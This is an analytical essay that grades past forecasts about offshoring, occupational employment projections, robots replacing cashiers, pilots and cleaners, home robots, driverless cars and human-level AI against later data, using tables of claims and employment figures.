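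The Princeton economist Alan Blinder made a larger and more careful estimate. In a 2006 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that some 28 to 42 million service jobs could become vulnerable to foreign competition. In a 2007 paper, he went through the list of occupations and estimated that 22 to 29% of US jobs were highly "offshorable." According to Ozimek's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019), Blinder asked whether someone must do the work in a particular place and whether its quality suffers at a distance. Data-entry clerks and programmers scored high on his scale from 0 to 100 because, unlike janitors and childcare workers, they don't have to work on site.

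Blinder was estimating how many jobs *could* move, and he did not expect all of them to go. It helps to grade three claims separately:

- **About a quarter of US jobs can be done from abroad.** This resembles a capability claim, though about people with an internet connection instead of a machine. The best evidence is a later household survey by Blinder and Krueger, in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*. They asked workers about their duties and had professional coders judge the answers, and every measure came out at roughly 25%. The claim is **true** by that yardstick, although Blinder helped to make it and it relies on people's judgment.
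- **Tens of millions more workers will begin to feel the job insecurity that factory workers knew.** This consequence claim **cannot be scored** as Blinder worded it, because "an element of job insecurity" could be very small. But the evidence is discouraging for it. In the survey for *Alternative measures of offshorability*, people with offshorable jobs had no systematically higher risk of layoff and no systematically lower wages.
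- **A quarter of US jobs will move abroad.** Blinder didn't claim this, though it is easy to see how a newspaper reader could come away with it. It is **false**.

Ozimek tested the fear by matching Blinder's scores with census data on job growth for 414 occupations. He found no relationship between how offshorable a job was and how fast it grew over the following decade. But the share of American workers based at home rose from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017, and it rose most in the occupations that Blinder had scored highest. Companies used the technology more to let employees work from home than to replace them with workers abroad.

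Ozimek also used surveys from Upwork, a website for hiring remote freelancers, which stands to gain from his enthusiasm for remote work. His main result comes from public data, though, so anyone can repeat it. A more serious limit is that he compared occupations with one another. Demand for computer work, which is highly offshorable, was rising quickly. If computer jobs at home would have grown even faster without foreign competition, some jobs did move abroad, and his comparison would not reveal them.

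Oldenski (2019), in *Do multinational firms export jobs?*, found that most US companies that increased their offshoring were also hiring more people at home. Highly educated workers gained, but those with less education or in routine jobs were more likely to lose work or pay. Blinder's warning was therefore better founded for these workers than the overall figures suggest.

### How well did the official forecasters do?

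The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts employment for hundreds of occupations every two years. It projects the size of the labor force and the economy, divides total employment among industries, and then divides each industry's jobs among occupations, allowing for changes in that mix. Hecker's article of November 2005 gave the results for 2014. He expected computer jobs to grow by 31%, more slowly than in the previous decade, partly because companies were sending routine work overseas.

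The table takes some projections from Hecker's list of the occupations that would add the most jobs and compares them with the 2014 figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the most job growth, 2014-24*.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2004 | Projected for 2014 | Actual in 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical assistants | 387,000 | 589,000 | 591,000 |
| Home health aides | 624,000 | 974,000 | 914,000 |
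| Software developers, applications | 460,000 | 682,000 | 718,000 |
| Customer service representatives | 2,063,000 | 2,534,000 | 2,582,000 |
| Registered nurses | 2,394,000 | 3,096,000 | 2,751,000 |
| Retail salespersons | 4,256,000 | 4,992,000 | 4,625,000 |
| Janitors | 2,374,000 | 2,813,000 | 2,361,000 |
| Personal care aides | 701,000 | 988,000 | 1,768,000 |

Some of these projections were very close. The two occupations most exposed to offshoring, software developers and customer service representatives, both grew more than projected, though some of the developers may be programmers with a new title. The number of janitors showed none of the expected growth. Personal care aides grew far more than Hecker expected, but the Bureau changed some of its categories in the meantime, which may explain part of the increase.

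The Bureau of Labor Statistics also graded its full set of projections in its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2004 to 2014. It was right about whether an occupation would grow or shrink 82% of the time, though guessing "grow" every time would probably have done fairly well too. Predicting which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole was harder, and the Bureau was right only 58% of the time, not much better than a coin toss.

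Hecker's projection of total job growth was badly wrong. He projected 18.9 million new jobs, or 13.0% growth, but the economy added about 4.9 million, or 3.4%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes full employment in the final year, so its method does not allow for a recession like that of 2007 to 2009. Labor force participation was also lower than projected. According to the Bureau's *Labor Force Projections Evaluation*, the labor force grew 6% instead of the projected 10%.

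The method divides a total among industries, so an error in the total affects nearly every figure derived from it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry Projections Evaluation* shows that projections were too high by 26% for construction and 28% for the information industries, which include publishing and software, but were within 3% for health care. Projections of employment shares were more accurate than projections of job numbers. The Bureau expected manufacturing to fall from 10.8% of jobs to 9.0%, and the actual share fell to 8.7%.

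Unlike BT with its 80 to 90% figure, the Bureau published its misses and compared its projections with those of a simple model. For occupations, this "naive" model assumes that every occupation keeps its present share of jobs. The errors in those shares add up to 13.6 percentage points for the Bureau and 15.6 for the naive model across detailed occupations, and to 5.3 and 9.5 across the 22 broad groups. The Bureau's error was therefore smaller by about an eighth for detailed occupations and by nearly half for broad groups. In a few cases the Bureau did worse than the naive model. Its projection for manufacturing jobs, for example, was 11% too high, while the naive model for industries came within 1% of the right number.

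This record is modest but much better than Riley's. Eight of the ten largest occupations of 2010 were on Hecker's 2005 list of the 30 expected to add the most jobs. A school counselor who used that list would have sent pupils toward nursing and software, which did grow, and would have known that many of the openings would be in shops and restaurants.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has not become much more accurate with experience. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, found that it had projected broad trends fairly well but had not improved over time. The Bureau's more recent *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that it projected the right direction for 86% of occupational groups from 2014 to 2024. This time its projections were too low. It projected average growth of 6.5%, and the actual figure was 12.9%.

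## Grading the claims about robots replacing workers

Marshall Brain's forecast that robots would hold half of American jobs by about 2050 has five steps. First, computers become as powerful as human brains. Second, researchers solve machine vision, which Brain considered the main obstacle because a blind robot can't clean a bathroom or drive a car. Third, robots match people at seeing, hearing, moving and handling objects. Fourth, firms buy robots to cut costs, and competition forces their rivals to do the same. Fifth, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear.

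Brain supported the fourth step with a short calculation. In 2030 a $10,000 robot would replace three employees who each worked six hours a day, and the owner would recover the cost in four months. The arithmetic is right at the 2003 minimum wage, since 18 hours a day at $5.15 comes to about $11,300 over four months. But it leaves out repairs and supervision, and it assumes that the robot can do everything the three employees did.

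Last, he argued that robots would not create work as earlier machines had. Ditch diggers who lost their jobs to the backhoe could find work building backhoes, but robots would build and repair other robots, and programming jobs were already moving to India. He counted 50 million jobs at risk, including 16 million in manufacturing and 3 million in transportation. That is 44% of the 114 million jobs in the census figures he used, though he then wrote that robots would hold "over half".

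Processing speed kept up with Brain's forecast, as the games consoles of 2020 showed, so the doubts are about the other four steps. Checkouts and kiosks are a useful test of the last two, competition and jobs, because they don't need vision or hands. If Brain was right about those two steps, these machines should have put millions of people out of work even without humanoid robots.

### The dated claims

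In *Robots-in-2015*, the sequel to *Robotic Nation*, Brain described airlines dismissing their pilots and stores then dismissing ten million workers. It is fair to grade these claims as forecasts because he asked readers to redesign the economy in response to them, although he wrote in the first essay only that the elimination of pilots "could happen as early as 2015".

| Claim | Kind | Deadline | Grade |
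| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone voice systems understand several languages | capability | 2013 | true |
| Those voice systems are flawless | capability | 2013 | false |
| Unemployment grows and the government can't stop it | consequence | 2014 | false |
| Airlines begin to fly without pilots | adoption | 2015 | false |
| Every big-box retailer uses automated checkouts | adoption | 2015 | partly true |
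| A large retailer introduces robots that stock its shelves | adoption | 2015 | false |
| Machines can handle nearly every retail transaction | capability | 2016 | partly true |
| Self-service systems eliminate five million retail jobs | consequence | 2016 | false |
| Retailers lay off ten million workers in about five years | consequence | 2020 | false |
| Machine vision makes significant progress | capability | 2023 | true |
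| Robots that see, hear and move roughly as well as people reach the market | capability | 2025 | partly true |
| Robots that handle objects roughly as well as people reach the market | capability | 2025 | false |
| A $10,000 humanoid robot can do the work of a cleaner | capability | 2030 | not yet due |
| Robots begin to replace workers on a large scale, starting in fast food | consequence | 2030 | not yet due |
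| More than half of the American workforce is unemployed | consequence | 2055 | not yet due |

The unemployment claim comes from Brain's FAQ, where he wrote in 2003 or 2004 that a main wave of robots replacing workers would begin ten years later. US unemployment averaged 6.2% in 2014 and fell to 3.7% by 2019.

### Five million retail jobs

On the day that prompted his essay, Brain used a cash machine, an automated gas pump, two self-service checkouts and the McDonald's kiosk. He expected such systems to spread until nearly every retail transaction "could be handled in an automated way", eliminating five million jobs in the fifteen years from 2001.

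The capability claim is **partly true**. By 2016 a machine could take payment for almost anything in a shop, and customers could buy most of the same goods online, but a cashier still had to check the age of anyone buying alcohol or tobacco. Actual use was much lower. Markenson (2026), of the food retailers' association FMI, reports that about 60% of grocery transactions still took place at ordinary cashier lanes and one third at self-checkout. Broderick (2026) notes in *Self-checkout may be faster for shoppers, but it comes at a cost* that the machines handle more than half of transactions in stores that offer them.

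The claim about lost jobs is **false**. Retail had 16.4 million jobs in 2001 and 16.6 million in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Retail Trade* (2026). It is also hard to believe that the machines eliminated five million jobs while growth created as many others, because the country had only about 3.5 million cashiers in 2003. The machines would have had to replace all of them and another 1.5 million people.

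We can estimate the hidden loss by comparing retail with total US payrolls, which grew by about 9% between 2001 and 2016. If retail had grown as fast, it would have had 17.9 million jobs in 2016, 1.3 million more than it did. Self-service machines can account for only part of that shortfall, since shoppers were also moving online. Some of the work moved to warehouses, where US employment more than tripled between 2003 and the early 2020s, from about half a million.

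### Cashiers and fast-food workers, then and now

Employment among the cashiers and fast-food workers whose tasks these machines took over is a more direct test than employment in retail as a whole. The figures all come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Those for 2003 are from *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003* and the wider *May 2003 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. The later occupational figures are from *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025*, and the restaurant totals are from *Employment for Accommodation and Food Services* (2025).

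| | 2003 | Latest | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cashiers | 3.46 million | 3.1 million (2025) | −10% |
| Fast-food and counter workers | 2.51 million | 3.9 million (2025) | +55% |
| All jobs in limited-service restaurants | 3.67 million | 5.71 million (2024) | +56% |
| All retail jobs | 16.14 million | 16.11 million (2025) | 0% |

The government has replaced the main fast-food job category of 2003 with "fast food and counter workers", according to O*NET OnLine's *Combined Food Preparation and Serving Workers, Including Fast Food*, so the 2003 figure here adds counter attendants to the old category. The restaurant totals, which don't depend on job titles, show almost the same growth.

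Cashiers' share of American jobs fell from 2.7% in 2003 to 2.0% in 2025, so Brain was right about the direction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports 155.5 million jobs in 2025. If cashiers had kept their 2003 share, there would have been about 4.2 million of them, 1.1 million more than there were.

Self-checkout is less clearly the cause of the decline. Grocery stores employed 824,000 cashiers in 2003. Based on the shares given in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cashiers*, food and beverage retailers employed about 930,000 in 2025. The later category is somewhat wider, but the figures show no sign of a collapse in the business where self-checkout is most familiar. General merchandise stores employed about 480,000 cashiers in 2003 and 500,000 in 2025, and gas stations also employed more than before. The losses came elsewhere, including in restaurants,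 drugstores and specialty shops. Some of those shops have installed checkout machines, but others have closed because their customers now buy online.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of cashier jobs to fall by another 200,600, or 6%, by 2035, and attributes this to self-checkout and online sales. It also expects about 521,300 openings a year, because so many cashiers leave for other work or retire. With that much turnover, a store can reduce its staff by hiring more slowly, so Brain's picture of millions of people dismissed at once doesn't fit the occupation. Retail employment as a whole has also been steady lately. The Bureau's *All Employees, Retail Trade* (2026), a separate count that covers only people on payrolls, stayed close to 15.5 million from July to November 2026.

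### Why the jobs did not disappear

Part of the explanation is that the machines arrived slowly. Brain's children ordered from a kiosk in 2003, but McDonald's didn't say until June 2018 that it would convert 1,000 restaurants a quarter, according to MPR News' *The kiosks are coming for your McDonald’s pals* (2018). Addady (2015) put the kiosks' cost to franchisees at $120,000 to $160,000, and noted that about 70% of McDonald's sales came from the drive-thru, where customers couldn't use them. Even at the 2025 average wage of $32,150 a year for a full-time fast-food worker, kiosks at the 2015 price would have to replace one worker for about four or five years to pay for themselves.

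Meyersohn reports in *McDonald's touchscreen kiosks were feared as job killers. Instead, something surprising happened* that when the kiosks did spread, chains moved cashiers to the kitchen, the dining area and the handover of online orders, and McDonald's created a job helping customers use the kiosks. Kiosks always suggest a milkshake or fries, which busy employees often forget to do, so customers tend to order more and the kitchen has more to cook. Mobile ordering and delivery added work at the same time. It is hard to say how many people restaurants would employ without kiosks, but growing sales clearly outweighed any labor savings.

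Self-checkout shifted much of the cashier's work to customers, who are slower and make more mistakes. Employees have to watch for theft, fix errors and approve sales of alcohol. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024) argues that such systems still rely on human help, only in new forms. It describes self-checkout as "so-so technology", the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's term for machines that reduce the demand for labor without much gain in productivity or benefit to consumers. The sociologist Christopher Andrews, who interviewed supermarket managers and union officials, found a mixed effect on the skills of cashiers, who did less scanning and more supervising.

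Self-service can still save a lot of labor. In *Customer‐employee substitution*, Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017) studied American gas stations from 1977 to 1992, when drivers were starting to fill their own tanks. Self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than similar full-service stations. If self-checkout reduced the number of cashiers nationwide by the same proportion, about 900,000 jobs would be lost, which is a large number but far below five million.

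Brain also expected competition to force every store to automate. He listed about twenty chains and predicted that any that didn't would go out of business. Several have since closed, including Circuit City, Borders and Toys "R" Us, but they lost customers to online sellers and cheaper chains, not to rivals that ran their stores with robots.

Some retailers have removed self-checkout machines without suffering for it. TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026) reports that Dollar General removed self-checkout from 12,000 stores in 2024 and that Target limited it to ten items. In a survey of 340 retailers, 36% planned to invest in it this year, down seven percentage points from 2025. Theft and mistakes are a major reason for the pullback. Customers fail to scan something in 1% to 4.8% of transactions, according to an estimate in Retail Customer Experience.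 American grocers keep about 2.1% of sales as profit, by Markenson's figures, so a store must sell nearly $50 worth of goods to make up for each dollar it loses.

Customers don't always want the machines either. A University of Illinois study found that shoppers preferred a cashier for fresh produce, flowers and bulky bags of dog food. But Datos Insights' *Global Self-Checkout Shipments Return to Historic Highs* reports that nearly 220,000 machines were shipped worldwide in 2025, the second-highest total on record. Stores seem to be settling on a mix of machines and cashiers, which Brain did not allow for in his argument about competition.

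The question may not be settled, because a job can survive one machine and then decline when a different technology removes the customer's reason to visit. Andrews told Meyersohn that cash machines freed bank tellers for more valuable tasks instead of causing mass unemployment, which was true for several decades. But the number of tellers in the United States has fallen from about 600,000 in the late 2000s to around 350,000, as customers began to bank by phone and branches closed.

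### Pilots, shelves and voices

Brain expected pilots to be the first large group to lose their jobs, because they were expensive and autopilots already did much of the flying. He thought that once one airline stopped using pilots, its lower fares would force the others to follow within a few years. The forecast is **false**. American rules still require at least two pilots on an airliner. The Air Line Pilots Association, whose 66,000 members Brain expected to be out of work, now represents more than 80,000.

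The technology was less of an obstacle than he might have feared. In 2020 Airbus completed tests in which an airliner taxied, took off and landed by itself using cameras, and a system that can land a small plane if the pilot collapses went on sale the same year. But airlines lack proof that a computer will cope with rare emergencies as well as two pilots do. Europe's aviation safety agency studied a much smaller step, leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit for part of a long flight, and concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show it to be as safe as having two. Unlike a shop installing a kiosk, an airline that wants to cut fares by removing pilots also has to persuade regulators and passengers.

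Brain predicted that in a 2015 store, every shelf and product would carry a radio tag, and mobile robots would bring goods from the back room and shelve them day and night. He thought the technology was "nearly in place". Walmart tested robots in its aisles, but they only photographed the shelves to find missing items, and the company ended the project in 2020. Robots have stocked drinks in some Japanese convenience stores since 2022, with remote operators to help when they fail. No large American retailer had introduced shelf-stocking robots by 2015, and none has used them to replace most of its staff since, so both the adoption claim and the claim of ten million layoffs are **false**.

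His claim about checkouts was more accurate, though only **partly true**. By 2015 many of the chains on his list had self-service lanes, including Walmart, Home Depot and Kroger. "Every" was too strong, since Costco had removed its machines in 2013 and brought them back only later.

In 2003 a caller could already ask a computer for an airline's telephone number, and Brain expected such voice systems to be flawless in ten years and to understand several languages with ease. By 2013 Apple and Google offered speech recognition in many languages, so the claim about languages is **true**. The claim that the systems would be flawless is **false**, and they continued to make mistakes after 2013. In 2016 a Microsoft system matched professional transcribers on one standard set of recorded telephone calls, with errors in about 6% of words, but noisy places remained difficult. McDonald's ended a trial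 of automated drive-thru ordering in 2024 after customers posted videos of its mistakes. A prediction that the systems would be "as good as a human listener" would have earned "true but late", at least for clear recordings.

### Better vision, clumsy hands

Brain's prediction of significant progress in machine vision by 2023 is **true**. The claim is vague, but it meets almost any reasonable standard. In 2012 a neural network reduced the error rate on a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs from about 26% to 15%. By 2015 the best networks had error rates below 5%, roughly the same as a careful person's. Brain deserves credit for this prediction because he made it while admitting that researchers did not yet have good methods.

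He was wrong about what would follow. He compared vision to the Wright brothers' first flight and wrote that once robots could see, they would "suddenly" find it easy to walk around and manipulate objects in any human environment. He predicted that these robots would take five million cleaning jobs and more than ten million jobs in stores. More than a decade after the breakthrough, people still do nearly all of that work.

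To pick up a cup, a robot has to see it, judge its weight and how slippery it is, apply enough force to hold it without breaking it, and correct its grip within a fraction of a second if it slides. People control their grip largely by touch, and robot fingers have far fewer sensors than human skin. Researchers could train vision systems on millions of photographs from the internet, but no comparable collection records the forces that fingers apply. Mistakes also matter more in physical work, because a program that mislabels one photograph in twenty is still useful, but an employer would not keep a cleaner that dropped one glass in twenty.

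Brain wrote that by 2025 the first machines able to see, hear, move and manipulate objects at a roughly human level would be leaving the laboratory for the market. Companies were selling humanoid robots that year. They could recognize objects, follow spoken instructions, dance and run, though a robot that finished a half-marathon in Beijing in April took about two hours and forty minutes and needed several battery changes. The claim about seeing, hearing and moving is **partly true**, because the robots fell short of a roughly human level when moving on stairs or cluttered floors. The claim about manipulating objects is **false**, and so is the forecast as a whole, since Brain described a single machine with all of these abilities.

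### Humanoid robots in 2026

Humanoid robots already sell for the price Brain forecast for 2030. His $10,000 is around $17,500 after inflation, and the Chinese company Unitree introduced a humanoid robot for about $16,000 in 2024 and a smaller one for $5,900 in 2025. However, neither could clean a bathroom. The basic versions have no working fingers, and the larger one runs for about two hours on a battery. Both are meant for researchers, teachers and entertainers.

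Robots with working hands cost more and do less than Brain's calculation requires. 1X has offered a household robot for $20,000, with deliveries planned for 2026, but company employees can control it remotely for chores it hasn't learned. At a BMW factory in South Carolina, robots from the company Figure loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over about eleven months in 2025. That was real factory work, but it was one repeated task in a place arranged to suit the machine. In January 2026, Elon Musk said Tesla's humanoid robots were not yet doing a significant amount of work in its own factories.

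The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of them Chinese. Even if each one replaced three workers, as Brain assumed, the total would be 39,000 jobs worldwide. The first wave of replacement he predicted in fast food is not yet due, and production could grow very quickly from such a small base. But he expected the robots to be ready by 2025, with five years to become cheap and common. Instead, they became cheap before their hands were good enough, and it is not yet clear whether engineers can fix that by 2030.

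The claim that more than half of the workforce will be unemployed in 2055 is also **not yet due**. The record so far is only weak evidence about it, because kiosks and self-checkouts each take over one task and leave employees with others. Brain's argument was about a machine that could do all of a cashier's tasks and any new job the cashier might move to. Nobody has sold such a machine, so the most important step in his argument has not been properly tested.

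### A robot in every home

Bill Gates made a more cautious forecast in "A Robot in Every Home" (*Scientific American*, January 2007). He thought robotics resembled the computer business of the mid-1970s, when he and Paul Allen started Microsoft. Robotics had impressive machines and enthusiastic hobbyists but no common standards, so programmers had to start almost from scratch with each new robot. He expected cheaper processors and sensors to help, along with shared software, which Microsoft had just begun to offer.

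Gates imagined robots as a nearly universal part of daily life, but he gave no date and admitted that nobody could say when, or even if, the industry would take off, so his main claim **cannot be scored**. He also cited two forecasts with deadlines. South Korea's government hoped to have a robot in every home by 2013. If we treat that hope as a forecast, it is **false**. The Japanese Robot Association expected the worldwide market for personal robots to grow from about $5 billion to more than $50 billion a year by 2025. Robot vacuum cleaners are by far the largest part of that market, and in 2024 companies sold about 20 million of them for roughly $9 billion. This forecast is also **false**, because adding lawn mowers, toys and other home robots would still leave the total far below $50 billion.

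His description of the machines was better than the market forecast. He expected most robots to look nothing like C-3PO, the humanoid robot from *Star Wars*, and to do specific jobs such as cleaning floors. This was fairly easy to predict because the Roomba vacuum cleaner had been on sale since 2002. But it proved more accurate over the next two decades than Brain's view that robots would take human form to fit into buildings designed for people. A flat disc on wheels can clean a floor without hands, balance or much understanding of the room.

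Gates's forecast was less accurate about the robotics business. Microsoft closed its robotics group in 2014, and the maker of the Roomba filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after years of competition from Chinese companies. Common software standards spread among researchers, mostly through a free system that Microsoft did not make. But they didn't do for robots what they had done for personal computers, because a robot's program has to work in a different kitchen in every house, while a program written for one computer can run on millions of others.

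### Driving in traffic

The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane doubted that computers would take over such work at all. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), they argued that a computer can replace a person when programmers can describe the task as a set of rules, as with approving a simple mortgage. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for a truck driver's left turn across oncoming traffic, because the driver is processing a constant stream of sights and sounds and guessing what other people will do.

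Their example looked safe in March 2004, when the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles over about 140 miles of desert and the best one managed a little over seven miles. But five vehicles completed a similar course in October 2005, and six finished a DARPA race through mock city traffic, with intersections and other moving cars, in November 2007. Google started its driverless car project in 2009. Waymo, which grew out of that project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020.

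By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and its cars routinely turned left across traffic. Waymo calculated that, over 127 million miles, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Baidu, a Chinese company, ran a service of similar size. The cars still work only in areas their operators have prepared, and remote staff can advise them in confusing situations, but nobody sits behind the wheel or steers remotely in ordinary traffic.

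Levy and Murnane's claim that driving in traffic would resist automation is **false**. They set no deadline, but the claim can still be graded because a single machine that drives in traffic disproves it. It would have been true if they had written "for the next ten years".

Levy and Murnane's reasoning has held up better than their example of driving. They were right that people couldn't write down a complete set of rules for it, but wrong to assume that programmers would have to. Engineers instead trained neural networks on enormous numbers of recorded situations, so the software could recognize a cyclist or predict a pedestrian's next step without an explicit rule for either. Brain made the opposite mistake with cleaning and shelf-stocking by assuming that solving vision would also solve the rest of the task.

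The skeptics have been right about jobs so far. Brain expected driverless vehicles to put every taxi, bus and truck driver out of work, though he gave no separate date for this. Waymo provides 400,000 rides a week, or fewer than 60,000 a day, while Uber arranges roughly 40 million trips a day worldwide, including deliveries. The United States still has about two million heavy-truck drivers. Waymo took eleven years from the start of Google's project to launch a public service, and more than five more to reach its present size. Each new city requires cars, depots, mapping, testing and usually permission, so driverless taxis have spread much more slowly than Brain's comparison with the web suggested.

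## Grading the claims about artificial intelligence

Ian Pearson, who compiled BT's timeline with Ian Neild, gave one of the earliest dates for human-level AI. In September 2006 he told an interviewer that the first computers as smart as people would arrive by 2015, according to Slashdot's *BT Futurologist On Smart Yogurt and the $7 PC* (2006). Elon University records his forecast that robots would be conscious and more intelligent than people by 2020. He thought engineers might then build aircraft afraid of crashing.

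The first claim was plainly wrong at the end of 2015. In an Allen Institute for AI contest that winter, the best program correctly answered 59% of the multiple-choice questions in a science exam for American 13- and 14-year-olds. Today's models solve mathematical problems that professionals had failed to solve for decades, but robots still can't clean an ordinary bathroom. The claim that computers match people is therefore **true but late** for written reasoning, and **false** if it covers everything that takes intelligence. The forecast of superhuman robots by 2020 is also **false**. The claim about consciousness **cannot be scored**, because researchers have no agreed test for it.

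One Slashdot reader quoted another Pearson forecast, that by about 2015 to 2020 people would tell a computer what they wanted, it would write the program, and nobody would need human programmers. The claim that computers would write programs this way is **true but late**, since AI coding agents now do it. The claim that nobody would need human programmers is **false**. The reader joked that people would still have jobs debugging the machines' code, which was more accurate than Pearson's forecast.

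### BT's timeline, entry by entry

Neild and Pearson put most of their AI forecasts in two sections, one on artificial intelligence and one on robotics. The table includes every entry in those sections that is about AI or robots and has a span of years ending by 2025. It omits entries on other subjects, such as biology, nanotechnology, materials, components and addiction to online games. Entries for "the 2020s" are not yet due, because that span runs to 2029. Near-duplicates share a row, and one compound entry is split into two rows. "Partly true" includes entries that came true late and only in part.

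| Entry | Kind | Deadline | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Band with synthetic voices in the top 20 | adoption | 2010 | true |
| AI pop group has a top-ten hit | adoption | 2010 | true but late |
| Emotionally responsive toys and robots | capability | 2010 | true |
| Computer agents as personal shoppers | capability | 2010 | true but late |
| Toys with network-based intelligence | capability | 2010 | true but late |
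| Chatbots that 95% of people can't tell from humans | capability | 2010 | partly true |
| First artificial electronic life | capability | 2010 | cannot be scored |
| Domestic appliances with personality | capability | 2010 | cannot be scored |
| Totally automated factories | capability | 2010 | partly true |
| Over 4 million domestic robots | trend | 2010 | true |
| Over 1 million industrial robots | trend | 2010 | true |
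| AI passes GCSE (English exam at 16) | capability | 2012 | true but late |
| AI as classroom assistants | adoption | 2012 | true |
| Action Man toys fight war games over networks | capability | 2012 | false |
| People have virtual friends but don't know which ones | consequence | 2012 | true |
| First divorce over an affair with a game character | consequence | 2012 | partly true |
| AI football manager | capability | 2012 | cannot be scored |
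| AI football teams as TV entertainment | adoption | 2012 | false |
| Fractal shape-changing robots | capability | 2012 | partly true |
| Insect-like robots in warfare | adoption | 2012 | partly true |
| Robot dolls and pets make up 10% of home telecom traffic | adoption | 2012 | false |
| Micromechanical gnomes | capability | 2012 | cannot be scored |
| Robots clean, wash, fetch and carry in hospitals | adoption | 2012 | partly true |
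| AI passes A level (English exam at 18) | capability | 2015 | true but late |
| AI companies illegally cloned | consequence | 2015 | cannot be scored |
| Highest-earning celebrity is synthetic | consequence | 2015 | false |
| Dolls with personality chip and full senses | capability | 2015 | false |
| 25% of TV celebrities are synthetic | adoption | 2015 | false |
| Expert systems surpass average human logic | capability | 2015 | true but late |
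| Expert systems surpass average human learning | capability | 2015 | false |
| People start to see computer agents as colleagues | consequence | 2015 | true but late |
| AI sales staff become stalkers | consequence | 2015 | partly true |
| Robot dance tutors | capability | 2015 | true but late |
| Android robots in factory jobs | adoption | 2015 | true but late |
| Fleets of robots tend and tidy gardens | adoption | 2015 | partly true |
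| Robots clean, wash, fetch and carry in offices | adoption | 2015 | false |
| Robot pest killers | capability | 2015 | true but late |
| AI imitates the brain's thinking processes | capability | 2017 | cannot be scored |
| AI teachers get better results than most human ones | capability | 2017 | false |
| People notice AI as a source of redundancy | consequence | 2017 | true |
| AI gains a degree | capability | 2017 | false |
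| Machines write most software | adoption | 2017 | partly true |
| AI students | adoption | 2017 | cannot be scored |
| Robots do the housework | adoption | 2017 | false |
| Robots guide blind people | capability | 2017 | partly true |
| Cybernetics in sport | adoption | 2017 | true |
| AI gains a master's degree | capability | 2020 | false |
| Machine knowledge exceeds human knowledge | capability | 2020 | cannot be scored |
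| Electronic pets outnumber living ones | adoption | 2020 | false |
| Electronic life form has basic rights | consequence | 2020 | false |
| Artificial insects and small animals with artificial brains | capability | 2020 | partly true |
| AI member of parliament | consequence | 2020 | false |
| Robots diagnose and repair themselves | capability | 2020 | partly true |

Of the 53 entries, 8 came true on time, 10 came true late, 12 were partly true, 15 were false and 8 cannot be scored. The on-time rate is 18% of the 45 entries that can be scored.

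Some of those eight forecasts were easy to get right. Emotionally responsive toys and classroom tutoring software already existed in 2005, and the two robot counts required only that growth continue. Others were more impressive. In 2010 an album by the synthetic singer Hatsune Miku topped the Japanese chart. In 2011 researchers in Vancouver reported that 102 automated Facebook accounts had made about 3,000 friends in eight weeks, so people did have virtual friends without knowing which ones. In January 2017 a Japanese insurer announced that it would replace 34 office workers with a system based on IBM's Watson.

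Several other grades depend on wording. GPT-4 did well on American school and university-entrance exams in 2023, which is good evidence that it could have passed GCSEs and A levels. But BT wrote that an AI would "gain" a degree, and universities award ordinary degrees to people. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but this was publicity and gave the robot no legally enforceable rights. The predicted divorce happened in Britain in 2008, over an affair in the online world Second Life, but a person was controlling the other character.

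### Kurzweil's reasons for 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's best-known predictions are for dates further ahead. In *The Singularity Is Near* he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil predicted the "singularity" for 2045, when machine intelligence would transform human abilities so deeply that life afterwards is hard to foresee.

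He predicted 2029 because he thought that by then computers as powerful as a brain would be affordable to almost anyone and brain scanning would supply the software. He expected the detail and volume of brain scans to keep increasing exponentially, so that by the late 2020s researchers could model every region of the brain and run the models on cheap hardware. The resulting machine would have human skills along with a computer's speed, memory and ability to copy what it had learned to other machines.

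Engineers instead built large neural networks, whose artificial neurons are only loosely based on real ones, and trained them to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in huge collections of text. After each wrong prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers. Over trillions of predictions, the network learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because these help it predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

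None of this required a map of the brain, and brain mapping is far behind Kurzweil's schedule. In 2024 scientists published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 600,000 times as many.

Kurzweil deserves some credit for predicting how AI would progress. More computing power was essential, although it came from companies spending over $100 million to train a single model rather than from $1,000 computers. He had also noticed the value of data. In July 2006 he gave a talk arguing that a machine could pass the Turing test within 25 years, and the notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, list the growth of enormous databases on the internet among the recent advances.

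Few experts clearly foresaw the route AI would take. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013 which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science came first, with 48%, while 40% chose neural networks, 36% large datasets, and 29% copying a whole brain in software. None of the respondents in the group of highly cited AI researchers chose copying a brain.

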